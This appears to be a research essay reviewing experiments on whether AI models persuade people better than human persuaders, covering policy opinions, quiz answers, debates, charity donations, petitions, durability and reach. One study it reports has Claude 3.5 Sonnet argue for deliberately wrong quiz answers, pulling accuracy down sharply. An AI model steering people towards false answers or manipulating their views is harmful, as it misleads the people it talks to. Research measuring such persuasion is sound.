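If a slow AI with long replies persuaded people as well as the unconstrained one, reply length would explain the whole loss. If it did as badly as the constrained one, the delay alone would be enough to explain the loss. A version with short, instant replies is also missing, and it would show whether shorter replies make the AI less persuasive even when there is no delay.

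A delay could reduce persuasion even if the text stays the same. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the AI's long, fast messages may have left persuadees less time to think of objections. A persuadee who waits a minute and a half for each reply has time to think of some, or to lose interest. Some of the 4.2 pp loss may therefore be due to the delay rather than to facts.

The limits may also have handicapped the AI more than the debaters. The AI's instructions were to persuade by providing information, which takes space. In 55 words, a single strong argument or a question might work better, so an AI with instructions suited to short messages might beat the debaters instead of tying with them.

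To separate the effect of facts from the effect of length, researchers would have to vary one while holding the other constant, for example by having an AI write 294-word replies with only two claims in each. None of the UK trials did this. The closest test, *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026), was on a different subject. An AI argued against a conspiracy theory that the participant believed, and each group talked to a version of the AI with one feature removed or changed.

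| Version of the AI | Words per conversation | Average fall in belief (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1,226 | 10.9 points |
| Told to be as short as possible while still persuasive | 588 | 13.8 points |
| Told to persuade without evidence or reasoning | not reported | 3.8 points |

Halving the length did not make the AI noticeably less persuasive. After adjusting for starting beliefs, the shorter version did 2.7 points better, with an interval from 1.5 points worse to 6.9 points better. Removing the evidence made the AI much less persuasive. The version without facts made less than one specific factual claim per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions, and used analogies and appeals to feeling instead. Costello and colleagues conclude that the right evidence may matter more than the amount of it.

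This conflicts with the UK result less than it seems to. The shorter AI in the conspiracy experiment made about 18 claims per conversation, down from 26, while the constrained AI in the UK fell from 37 to 12. If the UK's 4.2 pp loss came entirely from making fewer claims, the same logarithmic rule would predict a loss of only about 1.5 points for the drop from 26 to 18. A loss of that size is at the edge of the interval, so the data make it unlikely but don't rule it out. The conspiracy experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 6 or 7 points or more.

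Conspiracy theories also differ from policy questions. A person who doubts the moon landing has a specific reason, and one good fact can answer it. No single fact settles whether the UK should keep the monarchy, so a persuader may need to make more points. The version without evidence also lacked several things, including specific facts, sources and logical arguments, so the experiment can't show which of them mattered.

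### Was it confidence instead?

A rival explanation is that AI persuades by sounding confident. Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues proposed this in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), after an experiment in which persuaders tried to steer people towards particular quiz answers. They counted three kinds of words in the messages: maximizers such as "completely" and "totally", boosters such as "deeply", and hedges such as "maybe". Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet used more maximizers than the human persuaders, and people followed its advice more often when it used more of them.

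The researchers then estimated how much each feature of Claude's writing contributed to its total lead of about 8 points. Maximizers were the only feature with a clear effect, but they accounted for 1.4 points (interval 0.7 to 2.7), less than a fifth of the lead. The estimate for the number of words was larger, at 4.8 points, but so uncertain (interval −1.4 to 10.9) that the volume of text could have contributed much of the lead or none of it.

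Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether confident wording explained the AI's lead in their own conversations, and found that it didn't. Their AI used fewer maximizers and boosters than the human persuaders, so these words can't be the reason it won. It also used fewer hedges, which would make it sound more certain, but its lead didn't shrink when the researchers adjusted for all three kinds of words. In the quiz research, too, maximizers were only loosely linked to persuasion. DeepSeek v3 used them more often than Claude did but persuaded people less.

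Counting words is a crude way to measure confidence, as Schoenegger and colleagues acknowledge. "Raising the pension age would save £6 billion a year" contains no maximizer (a word like "totally"), but it sounds more certain than "it would totally save loads of money". An AI that makes 37 specific claims may come across as an expert, and it would then be hard to tell whether the claims or the apparent confidence persuaded people. Researchers could separate the two by having an AI make the same claims to everyone, worded confidently for a random half of persuadees and tentatively for the rest.

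## Do other comparisons with humans agree?

Other comparisons only partly agree with the UK trials. One chatbot beat paid strangers at steering people's answers in a quiz. Another did no better than paid strangers at changing opinions on immigration, and a third won about half of its debates against experienced debaters. A pooled analysis of earlier experiments found an average difference close to zero between AI and human persuaders.

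### A tie on immigration

The experiment most like the UK trials comes from a doctoral thesis in economics, *Safe and Effective Human-AI Systems* (Walter, 2026). In August 2025, Walter randomly assigned 847 US adults to chat with OpenAI's GPT-4o, chat with another participant or read a text. Everyone first rated, from 1 to 7, whether the US should admit fewer immigrants each year.

The persuader tried to moderate people's views by bringing them to 4, the middle answer, whichever side they started on. Walter measured how far each rating was from 4, so a move from 7 to 5 cuts the distance from three steps to one, but a move from 5 to 3 leaves it at one. Walter excluded people who started at 4.

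In the human condition, Walter paired two participants from opposite sides of the scale and randomly made one of them the persuader. Persuaders earned an extra $1 if they changed their partner's opinion, and they weren't allowed to lie or reveal their goal. Because the partners disagreed, persuaders could argue for their own side, which many human debaters in the GPT-4 trial couldn't do.

Walter also gave the human persuaders a list of fact-checked arguments. GPT-4o received the same list, with instructions to reply in two to four sentences and include at least one statistic each time. The third group read the list itself.

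| Condition | People | Average move towards the middle | Same move on a 0–100 scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 287 | 0.144 steps (P = 0.016) | 2.4 points |
| Human persuader | 283 | 0.095 steps (P = 0.143) | 1.6 points |
| Text | 277 | 0.243 steps (P < 0.001) | 4.1 points |

The differences between the three groups were small enough to be due to chance. Walter describes each change as roughly 10 percentage points, which is best read as about a tenth of the starting distance, not 10 points on an agreement scale.

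The tie doesn't rule out a small AI lead. GPT-4o moved people about one and a half times as far as humans did, close to the ratio between the AI and the coached debaters in the UK. But the gap was only 0.05 steps, and if the groups are treated as independent, its 95% interval runs from about 0.12 steps in favour of humans to 0.22 in favour of GPT-4o. An experiment would need roughly 7,000 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a gap that small, and Walter's had about 280.

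Low numbers don't fully explain why the two results differ, though. A lead of 0.22 steps is 3.7 points out of 100, which is less than the AI's smallest lead over any human group in the UK, 4.1 points. Both persuaders had much smaller effects in Walter's experiment.

Some of the movement may have been drift rather than persuasion. The experiment had no control group to measure drift. It also excluded people who started at 4, which makes drift towards the middle likely, because people with a settled view near 4 got in only if they happened to answer 3 or 5. The 275 human persuaders themselves moved 0.12 steps towards the middle, slightly further than the people they were trying to persuade. Drift should affect all three groups equally, but if it caused most of the movement, little of the movement was persuasion, which left little room for the AI to lead.

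Walter also had GPT-4o count the distinct arguments in each conversation. The AI used a median of five and the humans three. In the AI's conversations, each extra argument was associated with about 0.1 steps less movement towards the middle, but there was no such association in the human conversations. Walter suggests that the AI's later arguments were repetitive or put people off.

That seems to contradict the finding in the UK trials that more claims go with more persuasion. However, Walter didn't vary the number of arguments at random, and GPT-4o was instructed to end the conversation only when the participant was convinced. People may therefore have heard more arguments because they were harder to convince.

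Schoenegger and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Havin and colleagues that, like Walter's, found a tie in live conversation. People discussed controversial topics in Hebrew, and the language model was about as persuasive as human partners, even when people knew they were talking to an AI.

### Steering quiz answers

In the quiz experiment by Schoenegger and colleagues, the AI did outperform the human persuaders. The current version of the paper, which lists Jiacheng Liu as first author, describes an experiment conducted in February 2025 with 1,242 people from Prolific. 888 took a quiz of ten questions with two possible answers each, and 354 acted as persuaders. Quiz takers worked alone, with a human persuader or with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

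For each question, software secretly assigned the persuader to argue for either the right answer or the wrong one. The questions covered trivia, short-term forecasts and "illusions", in which one option was invented, such as whether the Incan or the non-existent "Shiamesh" civilisation lacked a written language. The two sides had up to three minutes per question, and each had to send at least two messages. The most persuasive persuaders and the most accurate quiz takers each won a £10 bonus, twice the basic fee, so the quiz takers also had a reason to think carefully.

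In 67.5% of cases, quiz takers chose the answer Claude argued for, compared with 59.9% for human persuaders, a difference of 7.6 points (interval 4.7 to 10.6). The difference was 3.5 points when persuaders argued for the right answer and 10.3 points when they argued for the wrong one.

These figures include people who would have chosen the persuader's answer anyway. Comparing accuracy with that of people who took the quiz alone better measures the persuasive effect.

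| Persuader | Accuracy when pushed towards the right answer | Accuracy when pushed towards the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.2% | 70.2% |
| Human | 78.0% (+7.8) | 62.4% (−7.8) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% (+12.2) | 55.1% (−15.1) |

By this measure, Claude's effect was about 1.6 times the human effect for right answers and 1.9 times for wrong ones. Part of the difference between the two directions is probably a ceiling effect, since people working alone already got 70% of the questions right. When the researchers dropped the 12 questions that nearly everyone got right alone, Claude's lead for right answers shrank to 2.7 points, a lead that could be due to chance (P = 0.11).

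Claude's lead also shrank by about one point per question, from about 13 points on the first to roughly four on the tenth. Human persuaders were about as effective at the end of the quiz as at the start. Claude's decline was clear only when it argued for wrong answers. Quiz takers who stayed confident in the right answer while Claude argued against it went along with Claude less often afterwards (60.5% against 72.6%). With human persuaders, the same experience made almost no difference.

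People seem to have learned to distrust an adviser that had confidently told them something they knew was false. This happens easily in a quiz where about half of the advice is deliberately wrong. It may be rarer in a conversation about the state pension age, where few people can tell which claims are false. The AI's fading lead in the quiz is therefore weak evidence that an AI's advantage on policy would shrink over repeated conversations.

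The result also depended on the model. In a follow-up with DeepSeek v3, quiz takers chose the persuader's answer 62.6% of the time, compared with 59.3% for human persuaders on the same types of question. That difference could be due to chance (P = 0.07), although DeepSeek had a clear lead when arguing for wrong answers, at 34.7% against 28.2%. The human results came from the first study, so participants weren't randomly assigned to DeepSeek or a human.

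Quiz takers had no stake in whether the Incas could write, and they lost nothing by giving up a guess. In politics, someone who has argued for lower immigration for years may have friends, habits and a self-image tied to that view. The experiment shows that a language model can beat paid strangers at getting people to accept an answer, but not how large its lead would be when people hold an opinion they want to keep.

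### Debates in front of judges

AI and experienced debaters perform about equally well in studies that use judges. In *This House Debates AI*, Umberto Belluzzo and colleagues entered Meta's 2024 model Llama 3.1 405B in 100 six-turn debates against 20 experienced debaters. The model won 51.2% of the time and ranked sixth of 21 by average performance score.

Both figures are less precise than they look. A hundred debates can't produce a win rate of 51.2%, so the figure probably counts the verdicts of all five raters in each debate, with 256 wins out of 500. If the 500 verdicts were independent, the margin of error would be about ±4.4 points. Raters of the same debate saw the same arguments and would often have agreed, so the true margin is wider, up to about ±10 points if they always agreed.

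The ranking is noisy too. The human debaters averaged only five debates each, so some would rank above the model and some below it even if all 21 were equally good.

Raters scored the model higher than the humans on clarity, confidence and formality, but about the same on evidence, originality and how convincing it was. The AI in the UK trials seemed to win by providing more information. If the debate format limited how much each side could say, the model would have had less chance to do the same.

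An earlier system performed similarly. *Can LLMs Beat Humans in Debating* (2024) describes Agent4Debate, in which several copies of a language model work together on one side of a competitive debate. The best versions, using Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, ranked level with or above ten human debaters according to both an AI judge and human judges. Only 30 of the debates were between the system and a human. Software transcribed the humans' speeches, leaving in verbal tics and adding errors. The AI judge marked the humans down for language, so part of the system's advantage may have come from the transcription.

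Project Debater, the IBM system that faced Harish Natarajan in 2019, had some of the same strengths. It built its speeches by searching more than 400 million documents, such as news articles and Wikipedia pages (Scientific American, *AI Can Now Debate with Humans and Sometimes Convince Them, Too*). In its first public debates, against two professional debaters in San Francisco, it gathered plenty of evidence quickly but sometimes rambled, according to the World Economic Forum's *This AI has been debating real humans* (2018). Fortune (2019) reported that in a later debate at the Cambridge Union it repeated itself and used a point about bias in AI as an argument in AI's favour. Language models today are much less likely to make that kind of mistake, so these events are weak evidence about current systems.

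### Written messages from professionals

Bai and colleagues found messages written by AI and by laypeople about equally persuasive, but suggested that professionals might write better ones. Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested this with messages from political consultants in *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts*. They showed 4,955 US adults messages for or against three positions: that vaccine mandates are a good response to pandemics, that US elections are rigged, and that deportations are a good solution to illegal immigration.

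On average, GPT-4's messages moved readers 3.0 points further on a 100-point scale than the consultants' did when arguing for a position, and 2.4 points further when arguing against one. The researchers had not preregistered this comparison. In the one they had preregistered, GPT-4 wrote in the style of the reader's own party and led by 4.2 points when arguing for a position. Its 1.1-point lead when arguing against one could be due to chance.

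The lead came almost entirely from messages associated with the political right.

| Issue | GPT-4's lead on the right-leaning side | GPT-4's lead on the left-leaning side |
|---|---|---|
| Rigged elections | 4.1 points | 0.9 points |
| Deportations | 3.4 points | −0.1 points |
| Vaccine mandates | 6.3 points | 1.5 points |

None of the differences on the left-leaning side is statistically significant. GPT-4 may have been better at right-leaning arguments, or the consultants' messages on that side may have been weaker, but three issues are too few to tell. The pattern suggests that an AI's lead can depend on which side it argues, which matters for the UK trials because they tested one side of each issue.

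The consultants also couldn't reply to anyone, so the experiment didn't test any advantage they might have in listening and responding, or the AI's advantage in speed. It shows that GPT-4 could match or beat professionals' written messages, not that it could beat a consultant in conversation.

### What pooled studies find

A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies into one estimate. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants, which together gave 12 comparisons between language models and humans. Different studies use different scales, so the researchers converted each result to Hedges' *g*, the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation:

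*g* ≈ (AI average − human average) / standard deviation

The pooled estimate was 0.02 (interval −0.048 to 0.093). On a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 25, AI would lead by half a point, with an interval from about 1.2 points behind to 2.3 points ahead.

The average difference was near zero, but AI probably led in some settings and trailed in others, and the average depends on which settings researchers happened to study. The researchers estimated that about 76% of the variation between results reflects real differences between the studies rather than chance. The average doesn't include the UK trials, which came out later.

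*A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models* reports in its abstract that the choice of language model, the design of the conversation and the subject together accounted for about 82% of the variation between studies. However, a statistical model with several adjustable numbers can fit 12 results closely even if none of those factors matters. The researchers also note how few studies they had.

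Huang and Wang's earlier *Is artificial intelligence more persuasive than humans* pooled 121 experiments with 53,977 participants and also found no overall difference in persuasiveness between AI and humans. The AI agents included virtual assistants, robot journalists and AI doctors, and the outcomes included perceptions and intentions as well as attitudes. The result is therefore weak evidence of how persuasive a current language model is when it argues about policy in a live chat.

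### Why the verdicts differ

The individual studies vary in almost every respect at once.

| Study | Human side | AI and format | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walter | Online participants, $1 for success | GPT-4o, two to four sentences per reply | Distance from the middle answer, 847 people | Tie |
| Schoenegger and colleagues | Online participants, £10 for the most persuasive | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, up to three minutes per question | Share choosing the persuader's answer, 888 quiz takers | AI ahead by 7.6 points |
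| *This House Debates AI* | 20 experienced debaters | Llama 3.1 405B, six-turn debates | Raters' verdicts, 100 debates | Tie |
| Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues | Political consultants | GPT-4, one written message | Agreement, 4,955 people | AI ahead by 2.4 to 3.0 points |

The outcome measured best explains the result of the judged debates, because one side can tie in front of judges and still change more minds. Walter's outcome measure also misses some persuasion, since a person who moves from one side of the middle to the other may show no change.

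The most plausible explanation for Walter's tie is that neither side could provide much more information than the other. In the UK trials, an AI that wrote about 55 words per reply did no better than coached debaters, and Walter's limit of two to four sentences probably kept GPT-4o to a similar length. Walter also gave the human persuaders the AI's facts, while the UK persuaders had to find their own. In the quiz, by contrast, Claude wrote about 70 words per question and the humans about 14.

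The text in Walter's experiment also fits this account. It delivered the whole list at once, and its estimated effect was the largest of the three. In the *Levers* study, GPT-4o was more persuasive in conversation than in a single message, but there it could use any facts. The explanation remains untested because Walter didn't include a GPT-4o that was allowed to write more. The GPT-4 debate trial is a partial exception, because GPT-4 beat humans while writing less than they did, though only when it had its opponents' personal details.

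Differences in pay among the human persuaders don't explain why only some studies found an AI lead. If weak motivation were the main reason AI wins, its lead should be largest where the humans had least to gain. But Walter's persuaders, who could earn $1, tied with the AI, while the much better paid UK debaters lost. Incentives may still matter within a single study.

Model generation is harder to rule out. Schoenegger and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Durmus and colleagues in which each new generation of models was more persuasive than the last, and the UK trials used newer models than most of the other comparisons. But newer models aren't always more persuasive. DeepSeek v3 came out after the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet used in the quiz and did worse on the questions they shared.

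In *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, 25,982 US adults read either nothing or one message of 150 to 250 words, written by human researchers or by one of 24 models. Each further increase in model size increased persuasion by less. None of these studies tested an old and a new model against the same human persuaders in the same conversations, so we can only guess how model generation affects the human–AI gap.

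The subject may also matter. In December 2024, Walter ran another experiment, on US support for Ukraine, in which GPT-4o again tried to move people to the middle answer. Their average distance from the middle fell by 0.44 steps, about three times as much as on immigration. It fell by only 0.05 in a group whose chatbot supported their existing views. The two experiments also differed in their prompts and dates, so the topic may not explain the larger effect. The Ukraine experiment had no human persuaders, so it is unknown whether GPT-4o would have been more persuasive than humans on a subject where opinions moved more easily.

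## Did the effects last, and did they change behaviour?

Most of the opinion change had faded when the researchers asked again months later, and the AI's lead over human persuaders had shrunk to 1.5 percentage points. Of the four UK trials comparing AI with human persuaders, only Study 4 measured an action. In that study, talking with an AI raised charity donations by more than three times as much as talking with a professional canvasser. About four and a half months later, the researchers detected no difference in a new donation.

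### Opinions five to ten months later

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed 2,782 of their persuadees again, 5 to 10 months after the original conversations.

| | Effect straight after the conversation | Effect 5 to 10 months later | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI persuaders | 12.9 pp | 1.9 pp | about 14% |
| Human persuaders | 7.3 pp | 0.4 pp | about 5% |
| AI's lead | 5.6 pp | 1.5 pp | about 27% |

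The share of the effect that remained is the later effect divided by the immediate one. The rounded figures give 14.7% for AI (1.9 / 12.9) and 5.5% for humans (0.4 / 7.3). The paper reports 14% and 5%, presumably because it used unrounded figures. The later human effect was too small to distinguish from zero.

There is only weak evidence that changes in opinion fade more slowly when an AI caused them. If the human persuaders had also kept 14% of their effect, it would have been about 1.0 pp instead of 0.4, and that 0.6 pp difference is well within the margin of error. With 1,000 people per group and a standard deviation of 20 points, the margin of error on a difference between two groups is about ±1.8 points, and the follow-up had 2,782 people split among AI, human and control conversations.

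The team did not preregister the follow-up, so they could have decided when to run it and whom to invite after seeing the main results. They reused the models from the original studies, which left them less room to search for a favourable result.

Earlier studies of AI persuasion, none of which included human persuaders in the follow-up, also found that much of the effect disappears within a month. *Levers*, by Hackenburg and colleagues, found that 36% to 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained a month later. Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025), a news agency report, gives the figure as "around half", which is too high. *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on a US experiment about the 2024 presidential race, reports that about a third of the effect on voters remained after a month. David Rand, who worked on both studies, told the news agency that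 effects lasting even a month are "comparatively rare" in social science.

Changes in feelings towards political opponents seem to fade sooner. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), 1,104 Democrats chatted for five minutes with a bot, either about how Republicans think about environmental policy or, as a control, about cats and dogs. The first group felt warmer towards Republicans than the control group did straight afterwards, but most of the difference had gone a week later.

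| Study | What the AI tried to change | Time since the conversation | Share of the effect left |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Synthetic Contact* | Democrats' warmth towards Republicans | 1 week | under half |
| *Levers* | UK policy opinions | 1 month | 36–42% |
| US election experiment | Support for a presidential candidate | 1 month | about a third |
| Expert-persuader trials | UK policy opinions | 5 to 10 months | about 14% |

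Persuasion doesn't seem to fade at a constant rate. If an effect shrank to 39% of its size every month, about 1% of it would remain after five months (0.39⁵ ≈ 0.009), but the expert-persuader trials found about 14% remaining after at least that long. Most of the loss probably comes in the first weeks, after which the small remainder fades slowly. This is a rough inference, because the studies used different models and issues, and nobody has measured the same group of people at several points over a year.

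### The people who did not come back

The four studies had 6,923 persuadees in total, so thousands of people are missing from the opinion follow-up. The comparison between groups is biased if different kinds of people returned from different groups. Even if the same kinds of people returned from every group, which would keep the comparison fair, the result would describe only the kind of person who answers a second survey.

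Suppose 1,000 people talked with an AI and 1,000 with a human. In each group, half kept a 4-point change and half kept none, so the true average is 2 points in both groups.

| Group | Returners who kept the change | Returners who kept nothing | Average among returners |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 400 of 500 | 200 of 500 | 2.7 points |
| Human | 300 of 500 | 300 of 500 | 2.0 points |

The AI now seems to lead by 0.7 points. The equal return rates, with 600 people returning from each group, are reassuring, but the people who returned could still differ between the groups.

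Hackenburg and colleagues compared the return rates and also used two methods that go further. One was reweighting, which counts returners more heavily if they belong to groups that came back less often. If 60% of a stance's supporters return but only 40% of its opponents, each returning opponent counts one and a half times as much as each returning supporter, which restores the original balance. Reweighting can correct for traits the researchers recorded, such as age or starting opinion, but not for whether someone's change of mind lasted, because nobody knows that about the people who didn't return.

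The other method was bounding, which recalculates the result under unfavourable assumptions about the missing people. If 45% of an AI group and 44% of a human group returned, the Lee method would drop 2.2% of the returning AI group. For ratings on a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 points, dropping the highest 2.2% lowers the average by about 1.1 points. In the worst case, a one-point difference in return rates could therefore account for most of the remaining 1.5 pp lead, but only a small part of the original 5.6 pp lead.

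### Were persuadees just being helpful?

Participants can often guess what a study is about, so some persuadees in the UK trials may have moved the slider because they thought the researchers wanted them to. *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?* (De Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2026) defines demand effects as distortions that arise when participants try to please the experimenter by confirming the hypothesis.

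Demand effects could explain the AI's lead only if they were larger with an AI partner than with a human one. This is possible, since long replies packed with arguments may make the study's purpose more obvious or make it feel ruder not to change one's mind.

The follow-up is evidence against the idea that people raised their ratings only to be helpful, at least for the part of the effect that lasted. They would have had to remember, half a year later, which way their partner had argued and still want to oblige the researchers. It is more likely that a few people really did change their minds. But the follow-up can't show that the other 11 percentage points of the AI's immediate effect were real, because opinions that people held for a week and then dropped would leave the same pattern as answers they gave only to be polite.

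The size of the immediate effect is better evidence about the part that faded. In *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018) signalled to participants in 11 classic tasks what the experimenter hoped to see, and used their reactions to estimate how much demand could distort a result. The bounds averaged 0.13 standard deviations. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, which measured UK policy opinions on a similar scale, 0.15 standard deviations equalled 3.7 points, so 0.13 would be about 3 points.

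The AI's immediate effect was four times the benchmark, and its 5.6 pp lead over humans was also larger than the benchmark. The 1.9 pp that remained is smaller, so the case for it depends on its having been measured after a delay. The benchmark is rough, because a live partner who argues for a stance might create more pressure than a sentence of instructions.

Other researchers tested demand effects by telling some participants the hypothesis. Mummolo and Peterson (2018) did this in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, which repeated five experimental designs from political science with more than 12,000 participants, and the treatment effects didn't change. *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* studied people recruited through Prolific, as the UK persuadees were. Participants who were told the hypothesis understood it, but it didn't alter their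 behaviour, judgments or attitudes. The summary of this paper appears on Prolific's website, and the company has an interest in the result, but the finding agrees with the larger studies.

In the disclosure experiment, some people saw the persuasive chatbot's instructions, so they knew which stance it was meant to promote. If they had been trying to please, they should have moved further towards that stance than people who hadn't seen the instructions, but they moved about half as far. They also reported more counterarguing (0.49 points higher on a 7-point scale) and found the conversation more manipulative (0.62 points higher).

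That result isn't conclusive, because the study presented the chatbot as outreach from a campaign. Participants could distinguish what the campaign wanted from what the researchers wanted, and some may have taken the disclosure as a hint that they were supposed to resist. Demand effects would then have made the disclosure look more powerful than it was. But the overall evidence makes it unlikely that politeness produced most of the AI's immediate effect, and even less likely that it produced the AI's lead over humans.

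### Giving away part of a £1 bonus

Changing a rating on a slider costs people nothing, so Study 4 tested whether AI could also persuade them to give up money. Each participant chatted with Claude Opus 4.6, with one of 18 professional canvassers or, in the control group, with an AI about a neutral subject. They could then donate any part of a £1 study bonus to Save the Children. The outcome was the percentage of the bonus donated, so an effect of one percentage point is an extra penny per person. The analysis adjusted for age, political ideology, and people's support for the charity and willingness to donate before the conversation.

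Hackenburg and colleagues revised the results after publishing the first version of the paper in June 2026.

| | Current version | First version |
|---|---|---|
| AI compared with control | +21.3 pp | +17.2 pp |
| Canvassers compared with control | +6.6 pp | +6.4 pp |
| AI's lead over canvassers | 14.7 pp | 10.8 pp |
| AI's effect divided by the canvassers' | 3.2 | 2.7 |

AI was clearly ahead of the canvassers in both versions. In the first, the interval for the canvassers' effect ran from 0.0 to 12.8 percentage points, so the evidence that they were more persuasive than a chat about an unrelated topic was borderline.

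The first version also reported that the share of people who gave anything was 6.0 pp higher with the AI than with the canvassers, and that the average gift among donors was 12.9 pp larger. Six extra donors per hundred people could add at most 6p per person, even if each gave the whole £1. The AI's lead in that version was almost 11p, so at least about 5p must have come from larger gifts. But people chose whether to donate, so the donors in the two groups may have differed in ways that affected how much they gave.

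The experiment compared one AI model with canvassers from a single firm. The researchers used Claude Opus 4.6 because it had done best in their earlier studies. They told it to explain in concrete terms what an individual donation achieves, because this approach had worked in earlier research on political action. The result shows that this AI was better than these canvassers at raising small sums by text.

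The people being persuaded also rated their partners on 14 questions about seven ways of encouraging people to give, such as stirring emotions or helping someone plan how to act. In the first version of the paper, the AI scored higher on all 14, although its instructions covered only one of the seven approaches. It may have used all seven without being told to. But its ratings could also be higher because people who liked their partner overall gave it higher marks on everything, or because people who had decided to give remembered the conversation as more moving.

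Donations are less prone to demand effects than ratings, because participants must give up money to please the researchers. This protection is limited here, since participants could lose at most £1, which they had just received. People in the control group could also have wanted to look generous, so comparing the groups removes the part of that motive's effect that was unrelated to the conversation.

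About four and a half months later, the team offered people another chance to donate and detected no difference between the AI and the canvassers (+1.4 pp, interval −2.2 to +5.0). The result is compatible with no lasting effect, but also with the slow fading of opinions. If 14% of the original donation effect had survived, the difference would be 2 to 3 pp, which is inside the interval. The data rule out a donation effect that stayed mostly intact, because the upper end of the interval is about a third of the AI's original lead.

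Fading also matters less for a donation than for an opinion, because a person who gave 60p in May has still given it even if they give nothing in September.

### Petitions and the gap between opinion and action

The AI's lead on opinions did not guarantee its lead on donations. Before Study 4, five of the eight researchers behind the expert-persuader trials had run two experiments on political action, with 14,779 people in total. AI models tried to persuade UK adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as facial recognition, tree protection and the voting system. Anyone who agreed entered their name and email address, which went to the petition's website. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic such as recycling.

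Conversations with the AI raised petition signing by 19.7 percentage points, but the researchers found no correlation between the effects on opinions and the effects on actions. Giving people information drove the change in opinions, as in the *Levers* study, but the researchers found no evidence that it drove signing or donating.

In the second experiment, the researchers tested eight strategies designed to prompt action. Some relied on emotion or commitment, while others gave facts about the issue or about what one person's contribution could achieve. All eight got more people to act than the strategy that had changed opinions most, and the differences among the eight were small.

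One possible reason is that the obstacles to changing someone's opinion differ from the obstacles to getting them to act. Someone may already agree that the government should protect trees and still not sign a petition, because they doubt that a signature matters or don't want to share their email address. More facts about trees would do little to change that, but a reason to think the signature counts might persuade them to sign. Someone who is unsure about a policy may also sign because the request was pleasant and took ten seconds.

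Hackenburg and colleagues said they ran Study 4 because of this gap between opinion and action, and they changed the AI's instructions accordingly. The AI beat the canvassers at fundraising with instructions suited to that task, so the result doesn't show that an AI that is better at changing opinions will also be better at raising money. The petition experiments had no human persuaders, so whether AI would also collect more signatures than a canvasser is untested.

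Study 4 also doesn't establish why the AI won. The number of facts it gave could plausibly explain its lead on opinions, but the petition experiments make that explanation doubtful for donations. Speed, message length, the choice of strategy and the canvassers' unfamiliarity with typing could each have contributed. In Study 2, slowing the AI down and shortening its replies removed its lead over coached debaters. Study 4 didn't test a slower AI with shorter replies, so it can't show whether the AI would have raised as much money at a canvasser's pace.

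## What do the results say about persuasion outside a paid study?

In the trials, AI moved strangers' opinions further than human persuaders did, on average, in a single typed conversation with paid participants who stayed until the end. For that advantage to matter in an election, voters would have to start and continue such conversations without pay, and the effect would have to last after they heard from the other side. Political groups that text voters with AI get roughly one recipient in a hundred into a conversation, so reach probably limits their influence more than persuasive skill does.

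Random assignment doesn't show whether a result carries over to other people and settings (its external validity). The UK persuadees had signed up for online studies, earned about £12 an hour and often took part again. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues also excluded people who failed an automated check that they were engaging with the task. That makes sense for comparing persuaders, but it leaves an unusually attentive sample. Hackenburg and colleagues found a significant AI lead in 45 of the 49 demographic, political and psychological subgroups they examined, so the lead probably isn't limited to one kind of persuadee. But everyone in these subgroups had agreed to have the conversation.

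### How many people would have the conversation?

The effect of a campaign on a whole population depends on two numbers:

average effect = share of people reached × effect on each person reached

Tappin (2025), in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*, argues that the number of people who see a message usually matters more than how persuasive it is, because exposure varies far more. Widely seen content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, but a very persuasive message is rarely tens of times as persuasive as an average one. Tappin is also one of the researchers who worked on the expert-persuader trials.

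In the invented example below, 1% of voters finish a conversation and 50% see an advert. The example's effects for the two kinds of conversation are close to those in the UK trials.

| | Share reached | Effect on each person reached | Average effect on all voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI conversation | 1% | 13 pp | 0.13 pp |
| Human conversation | 1% | 7 pp | 0.07 pp |
| Advert | 50% | 1 pp | 0.50 pp |

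The advert shifts opinion across all voters almost four times as much as the AI does, although its effect per person is one-thirteenth as large. To match the advert, the AI would need about 3.8% of voters to finish a conversation. A campaign with human persuaders could match the AI by getting 2% of voters to finish a conversation instead of 1%, since 2% × 7 percentage points is 0.14 percentage points, the same as the AI's total effect.

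The 1% figure is realistic. Before Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April 2026, a group supporting the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor, had an AI assistant text more than 1.1 million voters it had identified as undecided. Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026) reports that just over 10,000 replied, or about 0.9%. If the exchanges had raised support among those who replied by 13 points, the group would have gained about 1,300 supporters. Taylor won by a wide margin, so the texts are very unlikely to have decided the race.

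*Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* (Javaid, 2026) reports similar figures from Marty Santalucia of Vector Political, a company that sells AI texting. Santalucia said that 5–10% of people respond and that 10–20% of those exchange ten or more texts, which works out to 0.5–2% of recipients exchanging that many.

The people who reply are also unlikely to be typical voters. They may be more interested in politics or already lean towards the sender, and the trials found that AI had a smaller advantage over human persuaders among people who already agreed with the stance.

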